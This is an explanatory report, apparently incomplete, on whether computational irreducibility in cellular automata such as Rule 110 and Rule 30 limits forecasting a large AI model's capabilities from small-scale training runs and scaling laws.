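# Computational irreducibility and the prediction of AI capabilities from small-scale tests

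## The question and the ideas it rests on

A company that plans to train a large AI model usually trains some small ones first. The small models cost little, and their results help the company decide how large to make the big one, what data to use, and whether it is likely to earn back its cost. The results also matter for safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model that suddenly becomes able to find and exploit flaws in critical software once it passes a certain size. Its developer would want to know that before training it.

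This report asks whether tests on small AI models can show what a much larger one will be able to do. One argument that they cannot comes from outside AI. In the 1980s, the physicist Stephen Wolfram became convinced that the only way to learn what some systems will do is to run them, even when their rules are very simple. He called this property computational irreducibility. Several writers have since argued that large AI models have it too, and that their new capabilities therefore cannot be forecast. The argument uses terms from two largely unrelated fields, so this section explains each field's terms separately.

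### Cellular automata and Rule 110

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells that all change together, step by step. Each cell is in one of a few states, and a fixed rule determines its next state from its current state and the states of nearby cells. Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann came up with the idea in the 1940s. Wolfram's favourite examples are the elementary cellular automata, which have a single row of cells, two states (0 or 1, drawn as white or black) and a rule that depends only on a cell and its two immediate neighbours.

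Three cells with two states each can form eight patterns. A rule has to name an output for every one of the eight, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. This is Rule 110:

| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New centre cell | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as a binary number, is 01101110. This equals 64 + 32 + 8 + 4 + 2, or 110, which is why the rule is called Rule 110.

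Suppose the row starts with one black cell and white everywhere else. The black cell has white on both sides (010), so it stays black. The cell to its left sees 001 and turns black. The cell to its right sees 100 and stays white. After one step there are two black cells, and the same table then applies to the new row, and so on:

```
step 0       1
step 1      11
step 2     111
step 3    1101
step 4   11111
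```

The pattern grows only to the left. Its first four rows, read as binary numbers, are 1, 3, 7 and 13, though a reader who saw only the first three would probably expect 15 next. MathWorld's *Rule 110* continues the sequence with 31, 49, 115, 215, 509 and 775, which follow no obvious formula.

Many more steps do not settle the matter. Wolfram, in *A New Kind of Science* (2002), describes what the pattern looks like over thousands of them. There is a regular background of small white triangles that repeats every 7 steps, and near the left edge diagonal stripes arrive at intervals of exactly 80. Further right, small structures form, drift at various speeds and collide. Do they eventually wipe each other out, or multiply until everything looks random? Wolfram's view was that the only sure way to find out, "it seems", is to keep running the automaton. The hedge matters, since failing to see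 a shortcut is weaker than proving that none exists. (In the 1990s Wolfram's research assistant Matthew Cook did prove something related, that Rule 110 can carry out any computation, given suitable input.)

### Four classes and one conjecture

Not every automaton behaves like this. Wolfram (1984), in *Universality and Complexity in Cellular Automata*, sorted one-dimensional automata into four classes by how they behave from a random starting row. In class 1, almost every starting row leads to the same uniform state. Class 2 automata settle into simple structures that stay put or repeat. Class 3 automata produce patterns that look largely random. In class 4, localised structures move about and interact in complicated ways, as they do in Rule 110.

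Wolfram sorted the automata by eye, after weeks of looking at what Wolfram Science's *My work on cellular automata*, a note to the 2002 book, calls "screen after screen of patterns". The 1984 paper put all the elementary automata in classes 1 to 3, although Rule 110 is now a standard example of class 4. Wolfram later recalled that he had neglected some complicated patterns partly because their rules were asymmetrical, as Rule 110 is.

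Wolfram wanted to know how far ahead one can predict the automata in each class. Class 1 can be predicted without knowing the starting row. In class 2, a small stretch of that row is enough to work out what a given cell will be doing much later. A class 3 cell depends on an ever wider stretch of the starting row, though Wolfram guessed in 1984 that a simple algorithm could still work out the cell's value from that stretch. For class 4 he saw no method shorter than explicit simulation. But in *Undecidability and Intractability in Theoretical Physics*, Wolfram (1985) expected most class 3 automata to be irreducible too.

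A system is computationally irreducible if no method finds its later state with much less work than running it. For example, if an automaton shows one pattern on even steps and another on odd steps, one can find its state at step 1,000,000 by looking at the last digit of the step number. For an irreducible automaton, one has to carry out something like a million steps. In the 1985 paper, Wolfram writes that finding the answer takes about as long as reading the question in the simple cases, but exponentially longer in the irreducible ones.

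The idea first appeared in *Computer Software in Science and Mathematics* (Wolfram, 1984), a *Scientific American* article, and Wolfram argued for it in the 1985 paper. To predict a physical system faster than it runs, a computer has to perform more sophisticated computations than the system does. But a computer is itself a physical system, and it cannot predict its own behaviour faster than it runs. So no general shortcut exists for predicting a natural system that can act as a general-purpose computer. In 2002 Wolfram proposed the Principle of Computational Equivalence, which holds that almost any system whose behaviour is not obviously simple performs computations as sophisticated as any other's. The principle would make irreducibility the normal case, but it is a thesis that has not been proved.

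Computational irreducibility is different from chaos. In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measuring the present grow into large errors in predicting the future, and better measurements help for a while. Irreducibility would remain even with perfect measurements. Someone who knows the rule and the starting state exactly may still need, in Wolfram's words, "almost as many steps of computation as the evolution of the system itself" to predict the outcome. Wolfram Science's *History of computational irreducibility* notes that in the 1950s and 1960s people often discussed whether computers could calculate the weather faster than it happened, but thought the obstacle was poor data or rough equations.

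### Training, loss and scaling laws

The AI side of the argument is about language models. A language model is a neural network, in effect one very long formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The parameters start out random. In training, a program shows the network a piece of text, checks how much probability the network gave to the token that came next (a token is a word or part of a word), and adjusts every parameter slightly to make that token more likely. The program repeats this on an enormous body of text. The total number of arithmetic operations is the training compute. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters, and training it took about 3 × 10²³ operations.

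CSET quotes a phrase describing capabilities as "discovered, not designed". Developers choose the network's structure, the data and the training procedure, but they don't write the resulting skills into the model by hand. They test the finished model to see what it can do.

This first and largest stage is pretraining, and its standard measure is the pretraining loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, averaged over a great many tokens. If the model gave the correct token a probability of 1/8, its loss on that token is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. Some writers instead quote perplexity, which is the same information on another scale. A perplexity of 8 means that the average loss is the same as if the model were choosing among eight equally likely tokens each time. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), chief science officer at the AI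 company Anthropic, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses text. He calls it an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and points out that it does not depend on the next stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches the model to solve science problems, write code and act as an assistant.

Loss is popular with forecasters because it changes predictably with compute. When researchers train a series of small models and plot their loss against compute, the points tend to lie on a smooth curve, on which each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by roughly the same proportion. A formula fitted to such points is called a scaling law. By 2022 researchers had followed these curves across a range of more than ten million to one. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*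 (2025) describes the usual practice, in which developers fit the law to a chosen set of small experiments and use it to plan the large run.

But people usually care about loss only because they want a model that can do sums, answer medical questions or fix a program. Tests of such abilities are called downstream tasks. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that while loss falls smoothly with scale, performance improves steadily on some tasks, levels off on others, and gets worse on a few. Loss is still informative about tasks. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), models with the same loss had similar capabilities even when they differed in size or architecture, provided that the mix of training data stayed the same. Loss was related to performance on every task, but not always predictably, and for some tasks a lower loss did not mean a better score.

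Later training adds another source of variation. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) cites recent findings that what developers do after pretraining often brings out latent capabilities, so models built with similar compute can differ widely in what they can do. A forecast that starts from compute therefore has to account for loss, then task performance, then the effects of the developer's later work, and the curves look reliably smooth only for loss.

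### Emergent capabilities

Researchers were already calling some abilities emergent when *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defined an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability just by extending the trend from the smaller models. In its graphs, performance stays near random guessing over a long range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

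One of their examples, all of which are now dated, was three-digit arithmetic. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) repeats figures for three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%. A developer who had only the two smaller models would have had little reason to expect the largest model's score.

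Another example is Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Even the largest GPT-3 did no better than chance when given one worked example. Its developers suspected the network's design or their training method, and suggested a different architecture. But Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and roughly eight times the compute, later scored well above chance through greater scale, without any such change.

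Wei and colleagues noted that better data can lower the model size at which an ability appears, and they did not treat that size as fixed. CSET observes that their short definition does not require a capability to appear suddenly or to be unforeseen, though people usually have both in mind when they call a capability emergent. Since 2023, researchers have disputed whether the jumps occur in the models themselves or only in scores from tests that give no credit for a nearly right answer.

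Physicists and complexity scientists use the word "emergence" for something close to the opposite. For Krakauer and colleagues, a property is emergent when it allows a new and shorter description of a system, one that predicts well without the microscopic details, as fluid dynamics does without tracking molecules. Emergence in that sense makes prediction easier. They also ask what Wei and colleagues mean by "cannot be predicted". The answer depends on what is being predicted and what kind of impossibility is meant.

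### What to predict, and what "impossible" means

A forecaster might be after any of these:

- A trained model's answer to one prompt. The parameters are fixed, and the question is which words will come out. The nearest thing in an automaton is the colour of one particular cell at one particular step.
- The exact result of one training run, meaning the final value of every parameter and everything that follows from it. This is like asking for the whole row after a million steps.
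- The average score of a larger model on some test, taken over hundreds or thousands of questions. This is more like asking what share of the cells will be black.

A system's average behaviour can be predictable even when its details are hard to predict. Wolfram mentions automata in which the colour of a cell at a given step is hard to foresee, although black and white are known to occur equally often on average. He adds that in Rule 110 even such averages become very difficult to predict. So whether averages are easier to predict than details depends on the system.

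"Impossible" is just as slippery. It can mean:

- Undecidable: no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. Logicians found the first such questions in the 1930s. An example from Wolfram is whether a pattern in an automaton will grow forever or eventually die out. Simulation shows whether it has died by step 1,000 or step 1,000,000, but no number of steps is always enough. If the question sets a limit on the number of steps, it is decidable, because one can simply run them.
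- No cheaper than running the system. This is computational irreducibility. An answer exists and a known procedure finds it, at about the price of letting the system run.
- Not inferable from smaller cases. The small systems, however carefully one measures them, do not contain the information that would settle what the large one does.

The amount of computation needed to "run the system" depends on what is being predicted. To learn a trained model's answer to one prompt, one can run the model on that prompt, which is easy enough that few people will mind the lack of a shortcut. To learn what an untrained model will score, running the system means completing the whole training run, and a forecast that requires this is no use to somebody deciding whether to train the model.

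Irreducibility is also distinct from the failure of small-scale tests. A system might output 0 if it has fewer than a thousand parts and 1 otherwise. Anyone who can read this rule can predict the output instantly at any size, but tests on systems of up to 999 parts would show only zeros. Conversely, a system may be irreducible in every detail while its average settles early, so a small sample gives the average of a large one quite accurately.

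Wolfram's claim is about how much computation it takes to find a system's later state when the rule and the starting point are fully known. Wei and colleagues wrote about whether larger models' average scores can be predicted from smaller models. Getting from his claim to theirs would require showing that the obstacle to computing the details also prevents anyone from predicting the average from small models alone.

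## What has been proved about predicting cellular automata

### A complicated pattern with a short formula

Rule 90 is a good place to start, because it looks complicated and is easy to predict. A cell turns black if exactly one of its two neighbours is black. Otherwise it turns white, and its own colour makes no difference. From a single black cell, the first rows look like this, with dots for white cells:

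```
t = 0    ....1....
t = 1    ...1.1...
t = 2    ..1...1..
t = 3    .1.1.1.1.
t = 4    1.......1
```

Over more steps, the rows form triangles nested inside triangles. One can find the colour of a cell far down the pattern without running the rule, by counting the routes to it from the original black cell. Each black cell contributes to the two cells diagonally below it. Two contributions to the same cell cancel, because a cell with two black neighbours turns white. A cell is therefore black exactly when the number of routes to it is odd.

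A route of t steps that goes right k times must go left t − k times, so it ends at offset 2k − t from the centre, where a negative offset means left. The number of such routes is the binomial coefficient C(t, k), which counts the ways to choose which k of the t steps go right. So the cell at time t and offset 2k − t is black exactly when C(t, k) is odd. A nineteenth-century theorem by Édouard Lucas makes this quick to check. It states that C(t, k) is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every position where the binary form of k does.

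For example, when t = 10 and k = 2, the cell is six places left of the centre. In binary, t is 1010 and k is 0010. The only 1 in k is in the twos place, where t also has a 1, so the cell is black, and C(10, 2) = 45 is odd. When k = 3, or 0011, the cell is four places left of the centre. It is white because k has a 1 in the units place, where t has a 0, and C(10, 3) = 120 is even.

At step 1,000,000, this check involves 20 binary digits, while running the rule would take hundreds of billions of cell updates. The shortcut also works for other starting rows. One can work out the pattern from each starting black cell separately, then overlay the patterns, cancelling wherever two black cells coincide.

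*Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (Wolfram, 2019) compares Rule 30, Wolfram's favourite example of apparent randomness, with Rule 150, which is additive. Rule 30 is surprisingly close to being additive too. If black is 1, white is 0, and the left, centre and right cells are p, q and r, then the new cell in Rule 150 is the remainder when p + q + r is divided by 2. In Rule 30, it is the remainder when p + q + r + qr is divided by 2. The extra product, qr, means that the method for predicting additive rules doesn't work for Rule 30.

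Some cellular automata can be predicted without algebra because their rows follow a visible pattern. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of Rule 158. Starting from a single black cell, its even rows run 11101, 111011101 and so on, and its odd rows run 1110011, 11100110011 and so on. One can therefore write down row 1,000 without computing the 999 rows before it. Zwirn and Delahaye could see no such pattern in Rule 30 or Rule 110.

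### A computer inside Rule 110

There is better reason to doubt that a general shortcut exists for Rule 110, because the automaton can act as a computer. The standard way to prove this of a system is to show that it can imitate any Turing machine. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a head that moves along an unlimited tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a fixed table. It can run any algorithm that an ordinary computer can. Wolfram conjectured in 1985 that Rule 110 was universal in this sense, and Cook published the proof in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata* in 2004.

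Cook did not build a Turing machine directly out of black and white cells. He first invented something simpler, the cyclic tag system. It has a word made of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of strings, which it goes through in rotation. At each step it deletes the first digit of the word. If that digit was a 1, it also adds the current string to the end of the word. Then it moves on to the next string in the list, whatever the digit was. Neary (2008), in *Small universal Turing machines*, gives an example with the strings 001, 01 and 11 and the starting word 011:

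| Step | Word | Current string | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 011 | 001 | delete 0 |
| 1 | 11 | 01 | delete 1, add 01 |
| 2 | 101 | 11 | delete 1, add 11 |
| 3 | 0111 | 001 | delete 0 |
| 4 | 111 | 01 | delete 1, add 01 |

With a suitable list of strings, a cyclic tag system can imitate any Turing machine. The remaining step was to make Rule 110 imitate the cyclic tag system.

Cook's construction uses the background of small triangles in Rule 110's pattern, which he calls the ether, and the drifting structures, which he calls gliders. Different kinds of gliders move at different speeds, and when they meet they may pass through each other, vanish or turn into other gliders. Cook used groups of gliders with particular spacings to represent the digits.

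The word sits in the middle of the row. The list of strings comes in from the right, with a glider group that Cook calls a leader in front of each string. When a leader hits the next digit of the word, it destroys the digit and leaves debris that depends on what the digit was. If the digit was 0, the debris wipes out the string that follows. If it was 1, the string survives in a moving form, crosses the word and comes out on the left. There it meets gliders called ossifiers coming from the left, and the collisions fix the string in place as new digits at the end of the word.

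The construction depends on exact timing. Cook (2009), in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, gives a recipe for turning any Turing machine into a starting row. It calls for every string in the list to have a length divisible by six, for example, because otherwise a leader may hit the next digit wrongly after a rejected string. The ossifiers must also be far enough apart that none arrives early and strikes a digit already in place. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) states that the construction works only for "admissible" cyclic tag systems and starting rows. One admissible system is universal, so the theorem still holds.

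A more important condition is that Cook's starting row must repeat one pattern forever to the left of the finite program and its data, and another pattern forever to the right. The computation may go on forever, so it needs an endless supply of ossifiers from the left and strings from the right. A finite arrangement of black cells on a white row would run out of both.

Neary notes that, on a white background, one can always decide whether a given finite row of Rule 110 will ever turn into another given finite row. This is because every finite pattern, including the one from a single black cell, grows only to the left, by exactly one cell per step. If the starting row is 5 cells wide and the target is 12, the target can only appear at step 7, so one can run the rule for 7 steps and check. This does not make the pattern from a single black cell predictable in general, though Cook's theorem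 does not prove it unpredictable either.

### Questions about an unlimited future

Universality has one immediate consequence for prediction, which follows from Alan Turing's proof in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program will eventually halt. Suppose such an algorithm existed. One could then write a program that applies the algorithm to its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and halting if the answer is "loops forever". The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so no algorithm can be right about every program.

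Cook's recipe extends the result to Rule 110 by mechanically translating a Turing machine into a starting row. The string 01101001101000 eventually appears if and only if the machine halts, because those 14 cells first occur in a collision that takes place only at the end of the computation. An algorithm that could decide, for every such starting row, whether the string ever appears could therefore also decide whether any Turing machine halts. Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every machine, so the question about the string is undecidable.

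No amount of computing power would overcome this impossibility, but it applies only to a narrow kind of question. The question must cover infinitely many starting rows. For any single row, the string either appears or does not, so either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" answers correctly, even if nobody knows which. The question must also leave the time open, because any limit on the number of steps makes it decidable.

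### Predicting a fixed number of steps

Running Rule 110 to find one cell's state after t steps takes at most about t² cell updates, because the cells that can affect it form a triangle t rows deep. A parallel computer with a processor for each cell could update a whole row at once and finish in about t rounds. These bounds don't rule out a much faster method.

*P-completeness of Cellular Automaton Rule 110* (Neary and Woods, 2006) gives the best answer so far. It proves that predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, where predicting means determining from the starting row whether a given cell will be black at step t. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size. NC is the class of problems that a parallel computer with a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows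 no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of the input size. Because predicting Rule 110 is P-complete, an NC method for it would give an NC method for every problem in P.

(There is a technicality about how to write t. In the formal problem t is in unary, as a row of t marks, so the input has at least t symbols and t² updates count as polynomial time. If one wrote t as an ordinary number, as Wolfram's 1985 comparison assumed, a million steps would take seven digits to specify, and running them would count as exponentially slow.)

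Cook's proof did not establish this. It converted Turing machines to cyclic tag systems through an older kind of tag system, which stores the tape's contents as a number of identical symbols, so a tape of 50 binary digits can need about 2⁵⁰ symbols. The resulting Rule 110 computer works, but it is exponentially slow, and predicting it exponentially faster would only recover the speed of the original Turing machine.

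Neary and Woods removed the older tag system from the chain. This was difficult because a cyclic tag system cycles through its word with hardly any memory, so it cannot easily detect which symbols are adjacent. In the version in Neary's thesis, the system finds the symbol under the Turing machine's head by crossing out half the remaining symbols in each round until only that symbol is left. With 1,000 symbols, this takes about ten rounds. If the Turing machine runs for t steps, the cyclic tag system needs at most about t² log t steps, which is polynomial. Rule 110 simulates the cyclic tag system in polynomial time, so it is an efficient computer by the standards of complexity theory.

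If P and NC are different classes, as most complexity theorists expect, no parallel method can predict Rule 110 from every starting row exponentially faster than running it. In 2008 Neary stated this with the proviso "unless P = NC" because no one had proved that the classes differ. If the classes are equal, predicting Rule 110 is still P-complete, but this is no longer a sign that it is hard.

Even if the classes do differ, the theorem does not rule out some methods that most people would call shortcuts. Suppose that t is a trillion. Given the conjecture, the theorem excludes a method whose number of rounds is the square of the base-2 logarithm of t, which is about 40 squared, or 1,600. It does not exclude a method that takes the square root of t, which would be a million rounds instead of a trillion.

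Some smaller speed-ups exist. A block of 30 cells determines what the middle 10 will be ten steps later, so a program with a table of all such blocks (about a billion) can jump ten steps at a time. This is compatible with Wolfram's idea, which allows for a constant factor, but it raises the question of how much faster a method has to be before the automaton no longer counts as irreducible.

In a note at Wolfram Science, Wolfram lists predicting Rule 90 and other additive cellular automata among the problems in NC. He "strongly" suspects that predicting Rules 30 and 110 is not in NC, but adds that nobody knows how to prove this.

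### Trying to define irreducibility

Undecidability and P-completeness have had exact definitions for decades, but irreducibility was introduced without one. Zwirn and Delahaye tried to supply it, and their paper mostly covers definitions that seem right at first but fail.

The most literal definition of computational irreducibility is that the only way to reach row n of a cellular automaton is to compute rows 1 to n − 1 first. This is too strict, because a program could compute a slightly altered version of each row and undo the alterations at the end. It would reach row n without producing the real rows in between, but it would not save any work.

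Another possibility is to measure how complicated the rows are, for example by the length of the shortest program that prints a row. But this length can grow even when an automaton is easy to predict. If an automaton adds one black cell to each end of a black bar at every step, the shortest program for row n has to contain the number n, so it tends to get longer as n grows. Charles Bennett's logical depth instead measures roughly how long the shortest program takes to run. It fails for systems whose output is only yes or no, since a tiny program can print either answer at once. It also allows a different program for each row, whereas a shortcut in Wolfram's sense has to be one method that works for all n.

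One could also define irreducibility by speed alone, requiring that no program find row n in fewer than about n² steps. Zwirn and Delahaye thought this left out part of the intuition, that a program has to follow roughly the same path as the automaton. They tried to capture this in their final definition, which calls an automaton irreducible if every program that computes its rows is an "approximation" of a simulation. Such a program must produce, in order, intermediate results from which a second program can quickly recover each real row. "Quickly" means in a time that becomes negligible, as n grows, compared with the average time for one simulated step.

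Zwirn and Delahaye used this definition to prove that no program can compute the rows of an irreducible automaton much faster than the best simulation. By definition, any program that computes these rows also produces intermediate results, so it can be modified to recover each row as it runs. The extra work is negligible in total, and the modified program is a true simulation. If the original program were much faster than the best simulation, the modified one would be too, which is impossible.

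The phrase "more or less the same path" is hard to interpret. Simulating n rows of Rule 30 takes about n² steps, or about n steps per row on average. But row n has up to 2n + 1 cells, and even changing the colour of each one takes about that long. Read literally, the definition would seem not to count a program that kept every row with black and white swapped as an approximation, and the existence of such a program would make Rule 30 reducible. Yet the definition was meant to permit harmless differences of this kind. It works better when each output is short and takes a long time to compute.

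The paper also did not prove that any explicit system is irreducible. Zwirn and Delahaye list some candidates, including Rule 30, Rule 110, the nth prime number and 2ⁿ written in decimal. The last looks like a poor candidate, because squaring repeatedly (from 2⁸ to 2¹⁶ to 2³² and so on) with a fast multiplication method takes much less work than producing every power in turn. A complicated appearance is poor evidence of irreducibility. Powers of 3 written in base 6 follow the rule of a cellular automaton exactly and form a complicated-looking pattern, but Wolfram uses repeated squaring to reach the nth power in about log n multiplications.

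One related theorem is unconditional, and Zwirn and Delahaye mention it in passing. Some problems that a computer can solve in a certain time cannot be solved in substantially less. An efficient universal Turing machine can run the programs for those problems with little delay, so nobody can speed up such a machine on all its inputs by more than a modest factor, roughly the square of a logarithm. This is a provable form of Wolfram's 1985 argument. But Rule 110 simulates other machines with a much greater delay, which leaves room for a correspondingly greater speed-up. The theorem also doesn't limit the speed-up on any single input.

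### Rule 30 and the prize problems

People often treat universality, undecidability, P-completeness and irreducibility as one property. They are related, but each makes a different claim, and the evidence for each is different:

| Claim | Rule 110 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Universality: some starting row makes it carry out any given computation | Theorem (Cook) | Conjecture |
| Undecidability: no algorithm answers certain questions about its unlimited future for every starting row | Theorem, from universality | Would follow from universality |
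| P-completeness: predicting t steps is as hard as any problem in P | Theorem (Neary and Woods) | Not proved |
| Irreducibility: no method is much faster than running it | Conjecture | Conjecture |

Universality does not imply that every run is hard to predict. Rule 110 is universal, and from an all-white row it stays white forever.

Of the 256 elementary cellular automata, Wolfram lists only Rule 110 and three simple transformations of it as proven universal. According to Wolfram Science, perhaps 27 of the 256 will turn out to be universal. Wolfram thinks Rule 30 should be one of them, but its pattern lacks the separate moving parts that Cook assembled to prove Rule 110 universal, so there is no obvious way to begin a proof.

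In October 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about Rule 30. The questions concern the centre column of the pattern that grows from one black cell. The column starts 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and looks random from then on. The three questions are whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white occur equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least on the order of n steps. In October 2026 the *Rule 30* page of a hobbyist website, Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, listed all three as open.

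The first question, whether the centre column of Rule 30 ever becomes periodic, has seen the most progress. Wolfram computed a billion cells of the column and found no sign of a period, but one could still appear later. In a four-colour automaton he describes, the centre column looks quite random for about 250 steps and then stays one colour for at least the next million. Erica Jen proved in 1986 that no two columns of Rule 30 can both become periodic. Her proof uses the fact that two neighbouring columns determine the next column to the left, and so on across the pattern. If both were periodic, everything to their left would be periodic too, which is impossible in a pattern that began as a single black cell on white. The argument needs two columns, so it does not settle whether the centre column alone can become periodic.

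In September 2026, Condrey proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that if the starting row has a finite, nonzero number of black cells, no column ever settles on a single colour. The proof works backwards from a centre column that stays white forever. For any choice of starting cells to the right of the centre, exactly one choice of cells to the left produces such a column, and unless the whole row is white, that choice contains infinitely many black cells. A similar argument rules out a centre that stays black, though this already followed from Jen's work.

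The result depends on the details of Rule 30. If Rule 90 starts with a white cell between two black ones, the centre stays white forever because its two neighbours always match. Under Rule 30, the same starting row produces a black centre at step 3. Condrey does not claim the prize, because the proof does not rule out periodic columns that alternate between black and white or repeat in a longer cycle.

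An easy theorem addresses a different version of the second question, in which a fair coin toss sets the colour of each cell in the starting row. The centre cell is then black with probability exactly one half at every later step. In Rule 30, the left neighbour determines whether to flip the result from the other two cells. Since it is equally likely to be black or white whatever the colours of the other two cells, the new cell is too. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) proves this for a whole group of rules, but notes that it settles nothing about the column that grows from a single black cell. That column is one fixed sequence, which could be unbalanced even though the average over all starting rows is balanced.

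The third question is the closest to irreducibility. Wolfram strongly suspects there is no shortcut. He has run statistical tests on Rule 30's centre column and found no regularity, and has tried without success to train a neural network to compute it. Researchers can rule out some specific kinds of shortcut. The method for Rule 90 reads binary digits with almost no memory, so a similar machine might read the binary digits of n, starting from the units, and give the nth cell of Rule 30's centre column. According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), any such machine with a fixed, finite memory would need at least 8,191 internal states. That makes a simple formula of this type unlikely, but the paper does not answer any of the three prize questions.

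Someone could win the third prize with a "no" just by producing a fast program. A "yes" is much harder to prove, because the proof has to cover every possible program. Wolfram observes that almost all the explicit lower bounds known for such problems are little more than the time needed to read the input. Here the input is the number n, which has about log n digits, so a proof would have to raise the lower bound from about log n to n for one particular column of one particular automaton.

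### Chosen starting rows and exact cells

The theorems about Rule 110 are worst-case results. Cook, and Neary and Woods, chose their starting rows carefully so that the gliders would collide in the right order. A row of coin tosses is very unlikely to contain such a program at any given place. The chance of getting one particular pattern of 1,000 cells there is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorems would still hold if some method could quickly predict Rule 110 from almost every random row and failed only on the few that encode difficult computations. The tangle of gliders that forms from random rows gives some reason to doubt that such a method exists, but showing that typical rows are hard would take a different kind of proof, as would extending these results to neural networks.

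The theorems on bounded prediction are also about exact states. In the problem Neary and Woods studied, the answer is the colour of one cell at one step, and a method that was right 99% of the time would not count as a solution. The theorems do not cover averages or the coarse-grained behaviour of large blocks of cells, which may be easier to predict. In the first billion cells of Rule 30's centre column, 500,025,038 are black. Someone who guessed half without running the rule would have been off by 25,038, or about one cell in 40,000. To predict the colour of the billionth cell, the same person could do no better than toss a coin or run the rule.

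## The view that irreducibility puts new capabilities beyond forecasting

Wolfram's July 2026 essay *Towards a Theory of Bugs* is about programs that pass a long series of tests and then fail. Its main examples are Turing machines meant to add 1 to a number n. The tape starts with n in binary, and the machine runs until its head moves to the right of where it started. The number then on the tape is the output. To add 1 in binary, the machine has to turn any 1s at the right-hand end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, so that 0111 (7) becomes 1000 (8).

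Small machines have few possible rule tables, so Wolfram could go through all of them. With two symbols and three internal states for the head, there are about 3 million tables, and 8,934 of them add 1 correctly. One of the others gives the right answer for every input from 0 to 14, then returns 20 for 15. With four states there are about 4 billion tables, and more than 9 million of them work. One of the rest is right for every input up to 62, then returns 72 for 63. That answer has one wrong digit in binary, 1001000 instead of 1000000.

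Wolfram traced the cause in a simpler machine, which first fails at 7. The head sweeps left to carry the 1, and normally sweeps back without changing anything. But if the number ends in 111, the head makes extra moves on the way back and writes a wrong digit.

The essay gives many more examples. One machine gives only even outputs until input 32, for which it returns 9. Another seems to work normally until input 42, when it starts using more and more tape and never stops. A few similar surprises occur in ordinary mathematics. In a running count of the first 100,000 primes, those that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 stay ahead of those that leave a remainder of 1. They first fall behind at the 23,338,590,792nd prime.

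Wolfram calls the study of such systems ruliology, which he defines in *What Is Ruliology?* (2026) as "the pure basic science of what simple rules do". He argues that induction fails in ruliology. Scientists often conclude that something will always happen the same way because they have seen it do so many times, but in his view an exception may always lie just beyond the cases someone has tried. In his experience exceptions turn up regularly, sometimes after thousands or even trillions of cases.

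Random testing helps only if failures are common enough. If a program fails on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have about a 1% chance of catching a failure. Wolfram sees no general limit to how rare a failure can be. He compares the question to the "busy beaver" problem of how long a program of a given size can run before it halts.

He attributes all this to computational irreducibility, which always leaves room for a surprise after a limited amount of checking. But some of his examples don't seem to need this explanation. The three-state machine that fails at 15 also fails at 31, 47 and every other number whose binary form ends in 1111. Anyone who knows this simple rule can tell at once whether the machine will fail on a number with a million digits. It surprised people who had tested too few inputs, and would have done so even if its behaviour were entirely reducible.

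### How many tests are enough

In Wolfram's survey, the latest first error for machines with s states came at n = 2^(2(s−1)) − 1, which is 3 for two states, 15 for three and 63 for four. Induction therefore works for these machines if the tests go far enough. If the survey missed no later first errors, a four-state machine that correctly adds 1 to every number from 0 to 63 will do so for all larger numbers too. Some such limit must exist for every size of machine, because there are only finitely many machines of each size.

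The formula gives 255 for five states and 262,143 for ten, but it can't be right for every s. For any computer program, one can build a Turing machine that adds 1 correctly except in some cases that depend on the program. When the input ends in m ones, the machine first runs the program for m steps, and it gives a wrong answer if the program has halted by then. This machine has an error somewhere if and only if the program eventually halts. If the formula held at every size, testing such machines up to the limit would determine whether any given program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The same argument rules out any other formula that a computer could evaluate.

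If machine size is capped, whether at four states or four hundred, a finite number of tests is enough, though there may be far too many to carry out. But no single rule can give the right number of tests for machines of every size. AI forecasters also want a rule that works across sizes, but usually only as far as the next model or two. A formula fitted to small machines might hold that far and fail much later, and we can't tell from the proof where it would fail.

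The limit also depends on the most misleading machine out of billions, whereas a developer has one particular model. Even so, a language model's possible inputs, though finite, are far too many to test. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^4,699 different prompts of 1,000 tokens.

In Wolfram's Turing machine examples, the machine stays the same and the input changes, so the closest equivalent in AI is giving an existing model a prompt that nobody has tried. Predicting a larger model's abilities before it is trained, or a model's average test score, is a different problem. A failure on one prompt in a million could be disastrous if the model controls something important, but it would hardly change a benchmark score.

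### Wolfram on trained neural networks

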